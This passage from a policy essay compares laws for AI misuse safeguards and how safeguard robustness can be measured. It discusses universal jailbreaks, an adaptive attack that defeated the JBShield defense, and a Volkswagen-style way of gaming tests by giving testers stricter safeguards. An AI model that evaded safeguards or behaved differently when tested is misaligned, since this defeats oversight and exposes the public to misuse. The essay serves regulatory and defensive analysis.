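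Older laws may be more of a threat to developers. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, and no company seems to have said the same about a $1 million fine.

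In the same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections based on age.

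These cases show that officials can act without a law on AI safeguards and before a catastrophe. Such lawsuits are less useful against biological misuse, because they followed harm to identifiable people who could complain themselves or through their families. A deception claim also depends on what a company has told the public, so a developer that said very little about its safeguards would be harder to sue than one that described them in detail and got something wrong.

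### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 is a good example for opponents of outcome duties. It replaced detailed construction rules with a code that set out how a building should perform. Walls and roofs, for instance, had to provide "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside. Builders could follow an officially accepted design, or use another one if they persuaded the local council or a private certifier that it would perform as well.

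Over the next decade, builders put up thousands of houses with plaster-style cladding and little or no roof overhang. Water got behind the cladding and couldn't dry out. Many of the frames were made of untreated timber, which a revised standard had allowed, and they rotted. In a 2009 report for the government, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected (range 22,000 to 89,000) and that the total cost would be about NZ$11.3 billion.

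Owners then had to find someone to pay. The builder could blame the architect, who could blame the maker of the cladding, and all of them could say that a certifier or council had approved the work. Many developers set up a company for a single project and closed it afterwards. Private certifiers lost their insurance and went out of business. A defendant found liable could owe the owner the full amount, whatever its share of the blame, so councils, which still existed and had money, often paid much of the compensation.

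*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, a 2003 article by the political scientist Peter May, describes the affair as a failure of accountability in which the government gave builders and certifiers more freedom without making sure that anyone would answer for the results. In 2004, a new Building Act tightened the checks on the people who design, build and approve houses but kept a performance-based code.

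The code was only partly to blame. The permission to use untreated timber was itself a specific technical rule, and a bad one. Many apartment buildings in Vancouver also rotted in the 1980s and 1990s, under a much more prescriptive code.

Responsibility for a chatbot on a company's own servers is easier to assign than it was for New Zealand's leaky homes. One large company trains the model, runs it and controls the safeguards, and it is unlikely to dissolve when the project ends. Open-weight models look much more like the leaky homes. One company may train the model, a stranger may remove its refusals, a website may host the altered copy, and an attacker may run it on rented computers. Each party could say somebody else should have prevented the harm, and the stranger may be impossible to find.

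### Whether a technique mandate would do better

A technique mandate avoids much of this trouble because compliance is easier to judge. If a law had required a classifier on all traffic, Anthropic's lapse would have put the company in breach from the first day, and nobody would have needed to argue about how much risk it had created. Under an outcome duty, Anthropic could have pointed out that it found no clearly concerning misuse and still rated the risk as low.

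But a clear rule doesn't make a breach easier to find. Anthropic had full access to its own systems and still took eleven months to notice the lapse. A visiting inspector would most likely have checked only the public service and found no problem. And if the law had required only refusal training, the lapse would not have violated it.

The larger problem is that a technique mandate holds developers responsible for using a method, not for whether it protects anyone. Responsibility for the result shifts to the people who wrote the rule, and victims usually can't sue a legislature for choosing the wrong safeguard.

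| What the developer does | Law requiring a classifier on all traffic | Law requiring a low risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the classifier off for contractors | Breach | Breach if the regulator can show that the risk was too high |
| Runs a classifier that a novice can get past | No breach | Breach if the regulator can show that the risk was too high |
| Replaces the classifier with something better | Breach | No breach |

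The technique mandate produces a definite result in all three cases, but only the first result helps the public. The outcome duty gives the right result in all three, provided the regulator can prove its claims. A developer accused in either of the first two cases would bring its own experts and test results, and the regulator would need measurements good enough to withstand them.

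## Whether safeguard robustness can be measured well enough to require it

A regulator trying to prove a breach of the requirement before any harm occurred could measure the share of attacks that succeed, the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak, or the help a malicious user still gets with the safeguards in place. Attack success is the cheapest to measure but the least direct indicator of harm. Trials of how much help users get are the most direct, but they are slow and expensive. All three measurements are better at exposing a weak safeguard than at proving that one is strong.

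### Attack success rates

An attack success rate measures how often a particular set of attacks works. Software can run thousands of attacks in a day, which makes it easy to compare many models. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Attacks designed to get help with chemical weapons succeeded on a single attempt 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

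These figures depend heavily on how testers count. In an earlier study, the open-weight model Llama 2 7B complied with 31 percent of 160 prompts classed as harmful when it got one try at each. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 50 tries at each prompt, with a setting that makes answers more random. It complied at least once with 83 percent, without a jailbreak. Some of the prompts, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, were not harmful.

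The judge that decides whether an answer counts as harmful is usually another model, and it adds its own errors. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers to half of the attacks, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. But it misses more harmful answers from one system and raises more false alarms about the other, so their measured rates of harmful answers are 46 and 60 percent.

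A developer could lower its measured attack success rate by counting one try instead of fifty, adding questions that any model would refuse, or choosing a judge that classifies fewer answers as harmful. A regulator could prevent most of this by setting the number of tries, writing the questions and supplying the judge. It would still have to choose the attacks, and a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks hardly predicts how a safeguard will do against an attacker who adapts to it.

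### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers try 1,000 randomly chosen attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 0.3 percent, so the testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower than that. For n attacks without a success, this upper bound is about 3/n.

A limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate may be good enough for insults but not for help with weapons. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes nearly 30,000 independent trials. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 questions. A model that failed once in 10,000 times would have an 81 percent chance of completing that suite without a failure.

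Test questions are also rarely independent, because testers often write many versions of the same one. If each question has m versions and the results for those versions have a correlation of ρ, n attacks are equivalent to roughly n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent trials. With 40 questions in 25 versions each and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 attacks are equivalent to about 294 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.3 to about 1 percent.

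A more serious problem is that attackers do not choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1 percent chance of including one, so the safeguard will almost certainly get a perfect score. But an attacker who finds such a prompt by searching can reuse it and succeed nearly every time.

Asking a model the same question many times can reveal failures that a normal test would miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some questions, harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more tries. It proposes sampling from a less safe model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the difference between the two models. This method needs fewer samples to estimate how often rare failures occur, but the tester still has to think of a question that triggers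 them.

Expert red-teaming addresses that problem, but an expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur shows that one such trial can still be strong evidence. If experts break weak safeguards 90 percent of the time and strong ones 10 percent of the time, a failed attempt is nine times as likely with a strong safeguard. A regulator who initially thought a safeguard was equally likely to be weak or strong would then put the chance that it is weak at 10 percent.

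Those rates are illustrative. A regulator could learn the real ones only by having the same experts attack models whose weaknesses it already knew. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely have suitable models but almost never report such a check. Without it, nobody can tell whether the experts failed because the safeguard was strong or because they weren't very good at finding weaknesses.

### Hours and dollars

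The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak measures how much safeguards slow down a skilled and persistent attacker. UK AISI's times ranged from ten minutes to more than seven hours, which suggests that this measure can separate good safeguards from bad ones. At an assumed $200 an hour, five experts working 40 hours each would cost $40,000, a modest amount for a large company. The test would have to be repeated for each subject, because a model that resists biology jailbreaks for hours may be jailbroken in minutes on another subject.

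If robustness is measured by the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, developers can easily game the result through their choice of testers. Suppose this time varies randomly between experts, following an exponential distribution with an average of 40 hours. A developer that hires one expert can expect a result of 40 hours, but if it hires ten who work separately, the fastest will need only four hours on average. A law that required safeguards to last 20 hours would therefore give developers a reason to hire fewer or slower testers.

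The testers' incentives matter too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends paying testers a bonus for success, replacing those who do much worse than the others, and not giving them shares in the company. A regulator could also pick the testers itself and set how many there are.

Measuring the cost of an attack in dollars accounts for computing as well as labor, which will matter more as attackers automate their work. The research organization FAR.AI used this measure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testing four leading models under identical conditions to find the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

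UK AISI's testers got past GPT-5.6's safeguards on cyber tasks, but they had seen OpenAI's policies and its classifiers' verdicts, so their result is compatible with FAR.AI's. If a law did not specify what access testers should have, OpenAI would cite FAR.AI's result in court, a regulator would cite AISI's, and the judge would have to choose between them.

### The help that remains

The public ultimately cares about how much more harm a malicious user can do with a model than without it. Researchers usually measure this uplift by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates expert uplift trials as the most relevant evidence of risk but notes that nobody has standardized them.

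Results vary widely with the task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. Of the participants with models, 89.6 percent gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. This is worrying but hard to interpret, because the developers may not have meant their safeguards to block many of these problems.

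In a laboratory, models helped much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without models on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Of those with models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, though people with models tended to get further through the individual tasks.

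The laboratory trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, which would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended throughout, but the result was very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the models' effect on the success rate runs from a three-quarters reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Reliably detecting a doubling from 5 to 10 percent would take about 430 people in each group.

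The safety classifiers were off in this trial, so it measured the models' effect without them. To measure how much the safeguards reduce that effect, a developer would need a third group using the protected model. If the unprotected model had no clear effect, even a trial with this third group could hardly show a reduction.

This imprecision makes uplift trials easy to game. A developer that wants to report "no significant uplift" can recruit too few people, or set a task so hard that almost everyone fails. A law could guard against this by judging developers on the upper end of the confidence interval, so that a small trial would count against them.

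A cheaper approach is to compare a model's answers under different safeguard settings without human participants. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) does this for biology assistants, arguing that refusal rates are too coarse. Two of the six configurations it tested satisfied its rule. But it measures changes in benchmark results and makes no claim about real-world biological risk.

### A safety case from threat to risk estimate

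The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for turning such measurements into a decision. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, and from which attackers. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use, including those that keep the others working over time. Next, it gathers evidence, such as red-team results, which outsiders either collect or review. It also plans regular retests, because new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the retesting plan are enough to show that the safeguards meet the requirement.

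These steps could serve almost unchanged as a process duty, but not as an outcome duty, because a developer could follow all five after setting itself an easy requirement. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute asks what thresholds a developer should set for a given level of risk, and offers the work of Clymer and colleagues as one way to decide.

Clymer and colleagues wrote a safety case for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The threat is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered, and a red team tries to get the answers out of the protected model. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the same model would give without safeguards.

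The result is a curve for each tester that relates the number of requests answered to the hours spent evading safeguards. Testers whose accounts would have been banned can continue, but the developer adds to their hours the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team estimates.

The next step converts those hours into risk. Let Pᵤ(t) be the chance that a novice succeeds after working for time t with an unprotected model, and Pₛ(t) the chance with a protected one. If a novice makes Q requests per week, r requests take r/Q weeks, and evading the safeguards takes an extra E(r) weeks. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards only delay the novice's progress:

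Pₛ(r/Q + E(r)) = Pᵤ(r/Q)

The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ P(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long novices keep trying before they give up.

Suppose, for example, that ten novices a year each try for 26 weeks, a success does $10 billion of damage, and the safeguards double the time everything takes. After 26 weeks with the protected model, a novice is as far along as they would be after 13 weeks without safeguards.

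| Situation | Chance that each novice succeeds | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| No model available | 0.2% | $0.2 billion |
| Model without safeguards | 4% | $4 billion |
| Model with safeguards | 1% | $1 billion |

The protected model adds $0.8 billion a year to the expected damage, and the developer may release it only if that increase is below the threshold. After release, the red team keeps working, and the developer has one month to respond if the estimate is heading above the threshold, a limit that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. When they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak with their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

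The argument is clear about what a developer would have to prove, but its inputs are mostly guesses. Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody knows whether the number of serious attempts each year is closer to one or to 100, and the estimated damage is proportional to that number. A developer could get almost any result by choosing which experts to ask for estimates.

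A regulator could remove much of that freedom by setting its own values for the number of attempts, the damage and the novices' persistence. The developer would then have to measure only the delay. In the example, a limit of $0.8 billion would in effect require safeguards to at least double the time a novice needs.

Current red-team results fall well short of supporting such a claim. AISI's expert needed roughly seven hours to jailbreak a well-defended system, which is about one working day in a 26-week project. Any longer delay would have to come from novices' lower skill, account bans, and the developer fixing each jailbreak soon after someone finds it. Testers have measured these much less often than expert hours. The method also works poorly where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, because the developer would have no time to react.

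### How JBShield's score expired

Even an accurate measurement can become outdated. JBShield is a defense that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, and its developers reported an attack success rate of 0 percent in some tests. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, May 2026) tested it on the open-weight model Llama-3-8B with an attack designed to defeat it. The attack succeeded 46.2 percent of the time on average and 53.4 percent in the strongest of the five main setups. Recalibrating the defense did not help, and with one calibration the rate reached 64.1 percent.

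Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that monitors more of the model's activity. Their best adaptive attack on it succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This is an improvement, but Derya and Sunar designed both the defense and the attack, so someone else may well find a stronger attack. The replacement caught only 72 percent of one older type of attack, compared with 97 percent for JBShield.

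The published percentages use different denominators. The attack software tried 100 requests and produced a candidate for 88 of them. The 53.4 percent matches 47 successes among those 88, but the rate would be 47 percent among all 100. A regulator comparing the two defenses would need to notice this, although it doesn't change which one is better.

A score can also change without a new attack. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers on the same biology prompts. Most results stayed flat between October 6 and November 5, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. Users probably welcomed that change, but a regulator would want to know whether the model had also begun to answer more of the dangerous prompts, and a test run before the model's release couldn't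 show that.

### Volkswagen's road and laboratory results

Emissions limits for cars require an outcome that is measured by a precise, well-established test, and Volkswagen still cheated. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official laboratory tests and turned the emissions controls fully on during them. On the road, the software reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

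Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new models. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models the same year.

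An AI developer could cheat in much the same way by giving testers' accounts stricter safeguards than everyone else's. It could also give testers stricter safeguards by accident. OpenAI can make its models refuse more for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and someone who tests jailbreaks all day looks like such a user. Evaluators also often rely on the developer to supply the right version of the model, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

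An unannounced test of the public service through ordinary accounts would be the equivalent of a road test. It would be harder to arrange than a road test because companies ban accounts that keep trying jailbreaks. A law could require developers to let approved testers continue without disclosing which accounts are theirs.

### Which results a court could rely on now

A demonstrated failure is the strongest evidence available about a safeguard's robustness. If testers can reliably jailbreak a model for $300, they can repeat the attack in front of the developer's experts, so nobody has to argue about sampling or confidence intervals. A law could already require developers to fix such a jailbreak by a deadline, or restrict access to the model until they did.

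For models that run on a company's servers, a regulator could set a low minimum for how many hours of expert work it takes to break the safeguards against biological misuse. If the regulator chose the testers and fixed their number and access, a two-hour minimum would separate a system that broke in ten minutes from one that lasted seven hours. A rule that depended on the difference between 20 and 30 hours would mostly reflect which testers took part. For open-weight models, the relevant measure is the cost of a fine-tuning attack, which has often been so low that few models would pass any serious minimum.

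The law could also use attack success rates to set a minimum standard, provided that it specified how to count successful attacks and required regular retests. A high rate would prove that a safeguard was weak, but a low rate shouldn't protect the developer from liability, since JBShield's rate of zero would have qualified for that protection.

Uplift trials are too slow and imprecise to use for every release decision, but a government could pay for a large one every year or two to determine which kinds of model need strong safeguards. The risk estimate in a safety case is even less certain. A regulator could reasonably require developers to submit a safety case and penalize false statements in it, but it couldn't prove in court that the true risk was $1 billion a year rather than $100 million.

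## Rules that combine named safeguards with robustness requirements

It is much easier to show that a safeguard is broken than to show that it is sound, so a fair way to compare rules is to look at what each one requires after testers break a safeguard.

Suppose a rule takes effect on January 1, when most developers block dangerous biology questions with only an input classifier. On August 1, a researcher publishes a universal jailbreak that gets past these classifiers. Developers can retrain them within days to catch the published version, but simple variations still work. A lasting repair needs a different design, such as a classifier that reads the request and the answer together.

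| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | By when | Who can tell whether it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique mandate | Keep running the input classifier | No deadline | Any inspector |
| Test-score rule with new questions every month | Pass the new questions | The next test | The assessor, if the questions use the jailbreak |
| Named minimum with a deviation clause | Keep the classifier or use something as good | No deadline | An inspector for the classifier, an expert for a substitute |
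| "State of the art" duty | Match the most advanced safeguards | Unclear | Experts, who may disagree |
| Outcome duty with retesting | Retest, then repair or restrict the model | The deadline in the rule, if it has one | Testers with access to the model |
| Liability with a safe harbor | Keep its certificate | Usually the next audit | The certifier |

### Where the rule names a safeguard or a score

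A developer that does nothing about a jailbreak still complies with the technique mandate. It can add a better classifier but has to keep the old one until the legislature changes the law. In California, most bills signed in one year take effect on the following January 1, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page that tracks a state bill. The legislature finishes for the year by mid-September, which leaves too little time to pass most bills prompted by an August jailbreak. An ordinary amendment passed the next year would take effect about 17 months after the jailbreak.

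A deviation clause lets a developer replace a broken classifier immediately. But if the law treats the named classifier as sufficient, the developer can also keep using it after it breaks. The EU Code's security measures avoid this problem. Signatories must meet a security goal with measures "including" those on a list, and Samwald and colleagues define "including" as introducing a minimum, so a listed measure that thieves had learned to defeat would not be enough. A legislature could write a misuse rule the same way, requiring developers to keep novices from getting substantial help with a virus and, as part of that, to run a classifier or something equally effective.

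Such a rule must also specify when a developer may switch safeguards. If a regulator must approve every substitute first and takes six months, users are left with the broken classifier for those six months. But a developer that can switch first and explain later might install something worse. A sensible compromise would let developers add a safeguard at any time but require approval before they remove the named one. Running two classifiers for a few months would add little computation with the newest designs.

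A test-score rule with questions updated monthly, like those in China's question banks, could produce a much faster response. If enough of the September questions used the jailbreak to make a model fail, developers would have to deal with it before their next test. But new questions asked without the jailbreak would not reveal the failure, and a few that used it might not change the result. If 12 of 300 questions used it and the model answered all 12 but refused the rest, it would refuse 96 percent and pass a test with a 95 percent pass mark.

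The regulator could require developers to pass every question that uses a known jailbreak. Developers would then train against the published version, so the regulator would also need people who could write good variations. The test would no longer be static, and the regulator would need much the same expertise as it would to enforce an outcome duty.

### What "state of the art" means when most companies are wrong

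A "state of the art" duty doesn't name a technique, so nobody has to amend it when a technique fails. But someone has to decide what the state of the art is, and the obvious evidence is the practice of the leading companies, most of which use the broken classifier in this case.

The EU Code's glossary only partly solves this. It defines "best practice" as the measures that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time, so the providers collectively set the standard. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice and means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". If researchers had published a better classifier in June, the state of the art might have advanced by August even though best practice had not.

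The Code doesn't require a signatory to match the state of the art if a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the risk. This exception wouldn't cover a broken classifier, which can't rule out the risk. A signatory must also be able to justify its choice to the AI Office on request. But a developer could still argue in good faith that a two-month-old design was unproven.

A federal appeals court rejected a similar defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a 1928 storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied them. The court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend its classifier simply by showing that its competitors used it too. Unlike the radios, though, a new classifier might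 not be a proven technology.

Germany's Atomic Energy Act sets a stricter standard, the state of science and technology. In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court said that if science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers can't yet provide it, the authorities may not license the plant. The court also rejected the argument that the legislature should have written more specific rules, because it thought such rules would hinder both technical progress and protection.

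If no existing classifier could stop a jailbreak, an AI law with this standard would require the developer to restrict answers to advanced biology questions until one could. This largely answers the objection that the leading companies would define the standard, but it requires a regulator that follows the research closely and is willing to inconvenience many scientists.

### Reassessment under the EU Code

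If a rule requires both an outcome and retesting, the developer has to respond to the jailbreak. The EU Code comes close to this design. Signatories must keep an up-to-date framework, which describes how the company manages risk in general, and an up-to-date report on each model.

In the model report, the company explains why the model's risk is acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A careful company would list a public universal jailbreak. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report when such a condition occurs, or when it has other reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined the explanation. It must also repeat its full risk assessment. If it finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

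Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to believe the framework is no longer adequate. One of the Code's examples of such a reason is that safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective", which describes the August jailbreak. The signatory must then make any necessary update "without undue delay" and record what it changed and why.

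The deadlines are much weaker than the duties. The company should update the model report within "a reasonable amount of time". It has to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it, but the company decides when to approve it. If the internal review lasted until November 1, the office might not receive the updated report until more than three months after the jailbreak appeared.

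The Code sets firm deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. A jailbreak that has not yet led to harm would be a "near miss" at most, and near misses have no such deadline.

Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. One exception is for models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. A company might argue that a jailbreak changes none of these. The AI Office could reply that an appendix lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" under the heading of affordances and other sources of risk. The text would be clearer if it explicitly made a broken safeguard a reason for a new report.

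The AI Office can read about the jailbreak and demand information without waiting for the company. Outside evaluators could also test whether the repair works. The Code generally prevents companies from delaying the evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days, but it allows longer delays in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

### Principles first, rules later

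Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat the choice between requiring techniques and requiring outcomes largely as a matter of timing. Their example of a principle is that advanced AI systems should be safe and secure. One of their examples of a specific rule is that developers must fine-tune models using human feedback, a common way of teaching refusals. They argue that rules are easier to enforce and principles easier to adapt, and that specific rules encourage box-ticking.

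They recommend starting mainly with principles, while regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them and governments urgently build their own expertise. They expect the rules to become more specific over time, faster for some safety practices than for others. Some requirements could be specific from the start.

On this view, a law might already require some form of live screening for biological misuse on hosted models, because developers have several years of experience with classifiers there. It would be too early to specify how developers must prevent cyber misuse, since testers were still breaking cyber safeguards within hours in mid-2026. A specific rule could also expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it, so that an outdated technique would not stay in the law just because nobody had time to remove it.

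Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice and concede that more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Most of them still look right, such as that many safety practices are new and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The most doubtful is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

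That assumption is partly right in the August case. An official who couldn't design a classifier can still paste the published jailbreak into a chatbot and see whether it works. It is much harder to check a developer's claim that a new safeguard is better than the classifier it replaced. The regulator would need skilled attackers who could spend weeks trying to break the new safeguard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

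The work can also be expensive. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for, to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One investigation of that size a year for each of the 21 signatories of the EU Code would cost $8.4 million, not including salaries. A large government could easily afford this, but a small nonprofit might have to rely on the companies it investigates.

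Governments can hire the testers they need. UK AISI's testers have found jailbreaks that companies missed, although the institute doesn't enforce any law. Without such staff, an agency enforcing an outcome duty would probably accept whatever developers told it.

### Private certifiers and safe harbors

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a government agency could keep up. He points to the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacks funding and uses old computer systems despite support from both parties. Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private organizations, each of which would write its own safety standards. Developers could choose one of these organizations, which would audit them once a year.

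Certified developers would get a safe harbor, so victims couldn't sue them for harm caused by people who misused their models. Developers would still be liable for harm they themselves caused. They would lose the safe harbor if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the certifier revoked their certificate.

Ball argues that developers should be protected because AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, whose providers generally don't pay for customers' crimes. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. But an AI company can read a request for help with a virus and block it, while an electricity company can't tell how customers use its power.

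A private certifier could respond to the August jailbreak faster than a legislature, because it could change its standard the same week, but it might not. A safe harbor can then lock in a weak defense, which flexible standards were supposed to prevent. Suppose the developer passed its annual audit on March 1, and the jailbreak adds one percentage point to its yearly chance of having to pay $500 million in damages. Over the seven months until the next audit, the added expected cost is about $2.9 million, so without the safe harbor, a $2 million repair would be worth making. With it, the developer can skip the repair and keep its legal protection, unless the certifier intervenes or a court later considers the delay grossly negligent.

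To deter lenient certifiers, Ball's proposal lets the government revoke the license of any certifier it finds negligent, and all of that certifier's clients then lose their protection. Ball calls this "a blunt instrument". Developers would have a reason to avoid a careless certifier, but if only one client had behaved badly, a government might hesitate to expose several of its largest AI companies to lawsuits.

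He also suggests weaker forms of protection. The safe harbor could apply only to harm below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. That version makes more sense for biological misuse, because developers would remain liable for at least some of the worst disasters.

California considered a similar plan in SB 813. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. The bill's successive versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers less and less protection. Suppose a terrorist used the August jailbreak in an October attack, and the victims sued a certified developer that had done nothing about the jailbreak.

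An early version of the bill would have made certification a defense to the lawsuit. The law firm Pillsbury notes an exception for intentional misconduct, but the victims would have struggled to prove such misconduct. A later version would only have required the court to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victims could have challenged by showing that the developer ignored a public jailbreak for two months.

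Under the law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so a court can consider both the clean audit in March and the developer's inaction since August. This avoids most of the lock-in, but it also gives developers less reason to take part. Participation is voluntary, and the state has until January 2028 to set its criteria for verifiers. An earlier draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would also have required a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards and review them at least once a year, but the final law dropped that plan.

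Other proposals rely on outside audits or lawsuits. According to DLA Piper (2026), a bipartisan draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license verification organizations, which large developers would hire to audit them. A draft bill from a House Democrat, described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, would instead make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

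### A named minimum with a repair deadline

Lawmakers can name a safeguard and also require it to work. Computer security already has a rule that combines a specific action with a list that officials can update quickly. In November 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix software flaws that attackers were known to be using, which it lists in a catalog. The default deadline for newer flaws was two weeks. CISA can add a flaw to the catalog at any time without changing the order. The usual instruction is to apply the software maker's fix or, if there isn't one, to stop using the product.

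A similar rule for hosted AI models could require a classifier or an equally effective safeguard and set deadlines for responding to any universal jailbreak that someone demonstrates to the regulator. For example, developers might have 14 days to block the published version and 60 days to withstand variations written by testers the regulator chose. A developer that missed either deadline would have to restrict the affected answers until it succeeded.

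In the August case, developers would have to block the published jailbreak by August 15 and its variations by September 30. Anyone with the original jailbreak could check the first repair, and the chosen testers would judge the second. Developers could use any design, but running the named classifier would not excuse them from the deadlines or protect them in court.

The deadlines would be somewhat arbitrary. Fourteen days seems realistic for retraining a classifier, but 60 days might be too short for a new design. Developers in a hurry would probably block too much, and biologists would suffer most. The regulator could reduce the damage by letting developers keep full access for vetted scientists.

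A bigger weakness is that a deadline is set only when someone reports a jailbreak. Criminals who find one will keep it secret. Developers might also search less thoroughly if every discovery created a deadline. The law would therefore need to require regular adaptive testing and penalize a developer much more for hiding a jailbreak than for finding one.

Some companies now support fairly strong powers of this kind. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a power to block or reverse releases that threaten public safety. Two years earlier, Anthropic had opposed letting California officials judge its safety plan before any harm occurred.

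### Open-weight models

All of these rules work less well once anyone can download the model. The August jailbreak would hardly matter for an open-weight model, since an attacker can run the model without the classifier. A comparable failure for such a model would be a cheap fine-tuning attack that restored the virology knowledge its developer had filtered out.

Even if a developer fully complied with the EU Code's duty to withdraw or recall a model, the attack would still work on every copy already downloaded. Revoking a safety certificate would punish the developer but wouldn't protect anyone from those copies.

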